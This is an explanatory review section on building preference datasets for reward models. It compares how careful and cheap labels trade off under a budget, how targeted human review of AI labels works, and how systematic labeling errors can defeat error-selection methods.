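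The newer tests can mislead too. On RM-Bench, HelpSteer3's multilingual reward model scored higher than the English one, and both scored far above an older NVIDIA reward model, which got 70.7. The order changed when Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the English reward model raised the policy's score from 62.4 to 87.0, the older one raised it to 80.7, and the multilingual one raised it to only 69.8. The researchers trained each policy on prompts from its reward model's own dataset, which may have put the multilingual policy at a disadvantage. The English reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher may also have suited the judges of these tests.

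HelpSteer2's policies improved much less than its RewardBench score might suggest. After reinforcement learning with its reward model, the policy's score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but fell from 60.3% to 56.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wang and colleagues reached 8.28 on MT-Bench with the same reward model and a different training method. They did not train policies with the HH-RLHF or Open Assistant reward models, so their results don't show whether the 15-point lead over HH-RLHF on RewardBench leads to better policies.

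### Comparing datasets through the policy

Researchers can avoid reward-model tests by training policies directly on each dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public datasets, using direct preference optimization. They kept the training settings fixed and averaged each policy's scores over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, math and code.

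| Training data | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |

HelpSteer, the dataset with human ratings, improved both policies by less than half a point. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this partly to its small size. An AI judge also rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse, often because they lacked context or didn't make clear what the user wanted, and careful labeling can't do much to fix a bad prompt. The tests mostly measure correctness on math, code and knowledge questions, so they may miss improvements in the helpfulness that annotators cared about.

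Subject matter also had a strong effect here. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best results on both coding tests but lowered the Llama policy's score on a set of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs that looked best across all five. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on the main tests. This supports the idea that a smaller, cleaner dataset can beat a larger one, but no annotators did the cleaning. A language model rated the prompts and a reward model scored the answers. In most of the original datasets, the reward model scored the "chosen" answer higher only 70–80% of the time. Some of the other labels were surely wrong, but the filter may also have removed good ones that the reward model misjudged.

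## Combining a few costly labels with many cheap ones

A developer can also combine careful and cheap labels in the same dataset. The cheap labels might come from hurried annotators or a language model, and the careful ones from specialists. The developer then has to decide how to split the budget and which items get the careful labels.

### How the best mix changes with the budget

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fixed the budget and varied the mix of good and weak labels. A good label cost 1 unit and a weak one cost 0.10. Each task had two possible labels, such as right or wrong for a proposed answer to a science question. The good labels were the datasets' own answers, and the weak ones came from a half-billion-parameter language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the weak labels first and then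 on the good ones.

The table shows the most accurate mix at each budget. The label counts and spending shares are calculated as if the whole budget was spent.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Good labels | Weak share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 | 47% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 4% | 82% |
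| 4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a small budget, the developer can't afford enough good labels to train on, so weak labels are the better buy. With a large budget, good labels alone can bring the model close to its best performance. With a medium budget, the developer should start with weak labels, from which the model learns the task roughly, and spend the rest on good labels when additional weak ones would add little.

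The exact mix doesn't seem to matter much near the upper boundary. At 1,025 units, a variant that bought good labels for the items with the least certain model predictions also reached 82%, but 90% of its labels were weak. Those weak labels would take up nearly half the spending instead of 4%.

Adding two labeled examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 units, and even weak labels were good enough for these examples. Quadrupling the budget instead raised accuracy to 77%.

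### Why good labels win at larger budgets

The effective-number formula doesn't predict a switch to good labels. In a separate test with the same prices, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. By the formula, ten such labels are worth about 1.6 good ones but cost the same as one, so weak labels should be the better purchase at every budget. But the formula assumes random errors, and a small language model probably makes the same mistake on similar questions.

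Even a small shared mistake can produce a switch. Take the earlier example of a developer who wants to measure how much worked examples improve answers. Suppose that weak labels have flip rate *e* and that a shared mistake also shifts them by *b*. If the developer corrects for the flip rate, the two kinds of label measure the lead equally well when

$$\frac{1}{4B} = \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}\left(\frac{1}{40B} + b^2\right)$$

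where *B* is the number of good labels the budget would buy. The left side is the typical squared error with good labels. The right side is the squared error with ten times as many weak ones, including the shared mistake.

With a 30% flip rate and a shared mistake of one percentage point, weak labels give the better estimate up to a budget of 150, and good labels do above it. Halving the shared mistake raises that threshold to 600. Without a shared mistake, weak labels give the better estimate at every budget.

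*When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyzes a related choice in which the best mix is the same at every budget. A fine label gives *K* separate measurements of an item, while a coarse label gives only a weighted combination of them. Coarse labels are worth including only if

$$\lambda = \frac{c_F\,\sigma_F^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{c_C\,\sigma_C^2} > K$$

where *c* is the cost of a label, σ² is its noise, and *w* contains the weights. Suppose a developer wants to predict five equally weighted qualities of an answer, and the two kinds of label are equally noisy. An overall verdict would then have to be more than 25 times as cheap as a set of five ratings. Even if it were 50 times as cheap, the best plan would spend only about 5% of the budget on verdicts and lower the error by 2%, because verdicts can't tell the five qualities apart. A developer who cares only about the overall verdict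 would need a different calculation.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from the data how to split a budget between correct answers and people's comparisons of AI answers. The paper proves that this method makes the best use of the budget in large samples, but the method estimates statistics such as averages and doesn't train a policy.

### Larger models need fewer good labels

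Mallen and Belrose also compared models of different sizes on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's existing ability to answer the questions, but it brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's ability. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

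A likely reason is that a larger model has learned most of the answers from its original training text, so the labels only have to specify the task. The researchers call their evidence weak, and OpenAI's earlier training may have made GPT-4o mini's task unusually easy. The explanation also fits facts better than preferences, because a large model may have learned a chemical formula without learning how a particular group of people wants it explained.

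These experiments used no preference data, and every question had a known answer. The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers used to train the small model to label. At the stated price, those answers would have cost 8,000 units, almost twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model only stands in for a hurried annotator, but a developer who planned to build such a labeler would have to pay for them.

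### Sending people the labels an AI probably got wrong

The main experiment assigned its good labels to items chosen at random. A developer might benefit more from good labels by using them on items where the cheap labels are likely to be wrong. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) routes some items to experts and the rest to a model, with expert budgets covering 10% to 90% of the dataset. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates how likely each machine label is to be wrong, and people review a sample chosen using that estimate. Both papers treat the human label as correct, and the first simulated its experts by using the dataset's own labels as their answers.

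Pairs whose answers get similar scores from the reward model are the obvious candidates for review. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labeling these pairs and spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. But the annotator in that study was simulated, and every pair cost the same to label. Real annotators may take longer over close pairs and make more mistakes on them. If they are right 60% of the time on close pairs and 85% on clear ones, then by the effective-number formula a label on a close pair is worth about a twelfth as much as a label on a clear one.

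*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest saving on preference data. OpenAI's GPT-4o first labeled all the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice. Near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model disagreed, they replaced GPT-4o's labels with human ones. At the very bottom, they reversed GPT-4o's labels without human review.

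The next reward model learned from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labeled the whole dataset. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

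Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the different sets of labels. An AI judge compared each policy's answers with those of the model it was trained from.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
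| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows differ because the researchers changed the human labels before using them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit data. If they reversed every such label, the resulting labels are that reward model's predictions. In that case, the experiment shows that one reward model can learn to imitate another from a few well-chosen examples. The researchers needed all the original labels to produce the changed ones, so the experiment doesn't show that 6–7% of the human labels would have been enough.

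They reversed the labels because real annotators make mistakes, and those mistakes get mixed up with the difficult pairs that the method selects. This is a fair concern, but a developer using the method would face the same problem. The policy trained on the reversed labels beat the one trained on the originals, though only according to an AI judge.

The comparison with random pairs doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting either, because the random version apparently didn't repeat the human labels or remove doubtful AI ones. In a separate test on HH-RLHF with a weaker AI labeler, five rounds without human labels gave 75.7% accuracy. Adding targeted human labels without the repetition and removal gave 75.8%, and the full method gave 87.7%. Human labels on 5% of the pairs therefore did almost nothing until the researchers repeated them and removed doubtful AI labels. Random human labels might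 also have done much better with the same treatment, but the paper reports no such test.

Targeted review has also worked outside preference data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that about 42% of the labels were wrong in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. With help from language models, an annotator could reach 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. Correcting 5% of the labels by hand could have raised accuracy from about 58% to 63% at most, so the language models presumably made most of the corrections.

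### Stretching 500 labels to 50,000

A developer with very few human labels could use them to train an automatic labeler. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) did this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a language model's internal activity as it processes an answer to predict whether people would choose that answer. They trained the probe on 500 labeled pairs from HH-RLHF, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then trained a language model on the probe's labels with direct preference optimization.

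They compared this policy with ones trained directly on 500 to 5,000 human labels. The table shows the win rate of the probe's policy minus its loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by an AI.

| Language model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
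| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that direct training overtakes the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. That fits four of the five models, but on Gemma direct training was already ahead at 1,000. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so gaps of 6 points or less could be due to chance, but the gaps at 2,500 labels are too large to be explained that way.

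The effective-number formula gives a similar range. The probe matched HH-RLHF's labels 57–62% of the time. If HH-RLHF's labels are correct, 50,000 labels from the probe are worth about 1,000 to 2,900 human ones. The similarity between the ranges may be partly luck, because one probe supplied all the labels and its mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

The researchers suggest that the probe is close to the limit of human consistency, since annotators and researchers agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. But if both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate, a perfect labeler would match about 75% of the dataset's labels, so the probe has plenty of room to improve.

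At a minute per label, 500 labels take about eight hours and 2,500 take about 42. The probe is therefore most useful to a developer who can get only a few days of annotation, for example from a small community whose preferences no existing dataset covers. With a training method called IPO, the probe's labels gave better results than 50,000 human labels for three of the five models, though some of the answers in one of those comparisons were garbled.

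### When cheap labels mislead the selection

In most of these methods, the developer collects cheap labels for everything, trains a model on them, and uses that model to decide which items deserve a careful label. The developer then retrains with more weight on the careful labels and may repeat the cycle, as Skywork AI did when it used human labels to guide its AI labeling. This works well when the errors in the cheap labels are random, because a wrong label then stands out from the pattern in the others.

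Suppose an AI labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong, 1,000 at random and 1,000 because it favored a longer but worse answer. A reward model that learns this bias toward length will assign high probability to the 1,000 wrong labels the bias caused and low probability to many correct labels that favor the shorter answer.

If the developer reviews the 1,000 most doubtful labels, perhaps 700 will turn out to be random mistakes and 300 will be correct. Fixing the mistakes lowers the error rate from 20% to 13%, but all 1,000 length mistakes are still in the data, and they now make up 77% of the errors instead of half. Reversing the most doubtful labels automatically, as Xu and colleagues did, could even create more length mistakes.

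Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found a similar problem with real human mistakes. They used tweets in which experts had labeled each word's part of speech, and replaced up to 20% of the labels with wrong ones. Random errors were easy to find because they produced unusually high losses, but mistakes that people had actually made produced losses much closer to those of correct labels. When the mistakes were systematic, the model's accuracy appeared to rise on a test set with the same kind of mistakes, while its true accuracy fell. Sorting labels by loss still found more errors than more complicated methods, but tests with random errors overstate how well it works.

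*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on math problems. Each problem's cheap label was the answer the model itself gave most often, and the researchers could obtain the correct answer for 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores on six math tests for three sizes of Qwen 3.

| Labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
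| Cheap labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct answers, where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% correct answers, chosen by a trained selector | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing the problems for review where the model's answers varied most worked no better than choosing at random, and neither method clearly improved on the cheap labels alone. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer looks certain, so selecting by variation misses its mistake.

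The successful selector predicted which cheap labels were wrong and which of those would do the most damage, using correct answers the researchers had already bought. It also discarded doubtful problems that there was no budget to check, which may explain part of the gain. The random and uncertainty-based methods did better when the researchers removed all the cheap labels and trained only on the 20% of problems with correct answers, so adding cheap labels to good ones can make the result worse even if the cheap labels cost nothing.

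A developer can guard against this by using some of the careful labels on randomly chosen pairs, including ones the reward model is sure about. In the example with 10,000 pairs, a random sample of 200 would contain about 40 wrong labels, and in about 30 of them the AI would have chosen the longer answer. The developer could then change the AI's instructions and have it label everything again, which costs much less than having people correct the mistakes one by one. Xu and colleagues check some of the labels their reward model agrees with most, but they use less than 0.1% of the data and look only for major disagreement.

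The developer can also test the cleaned data against a random sample. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) suggests building a test set with partly verified labels for this purpose.

Random checks are inefficient if mistakes are concentrated in a few kinds of items. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, describe an image classifier that has seen only black dogs in training and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Their method sorts confidently labeled items into groups with similar features, checks one from each group, and then concentrates further checks on groups where it finds mistakes. For preference labels, one group might be pairs in which the AI chose a much longer answer. If 30% of the labels in a group are wrong, checking ten will reveal at least one mistake 97% of the time. But the method needs features that distinguish mistakes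 from correct labels. If the AI favors a confident tone and nobody has measured tone, the method will do no better than random checks.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes another option, in which people review the items on which two independent models disagree. Because reviewers see two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion, they should be less tempted to accept whatever the AI proposed. This can catch mistakes that one model makes confidently, but not those that both models make.

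All these safeguards depend on the careful labels being right. Reviewers as rushed as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment would probably approve many of an AI's mistakes, and a method that counts each human label four times would give those approvals extra weight.
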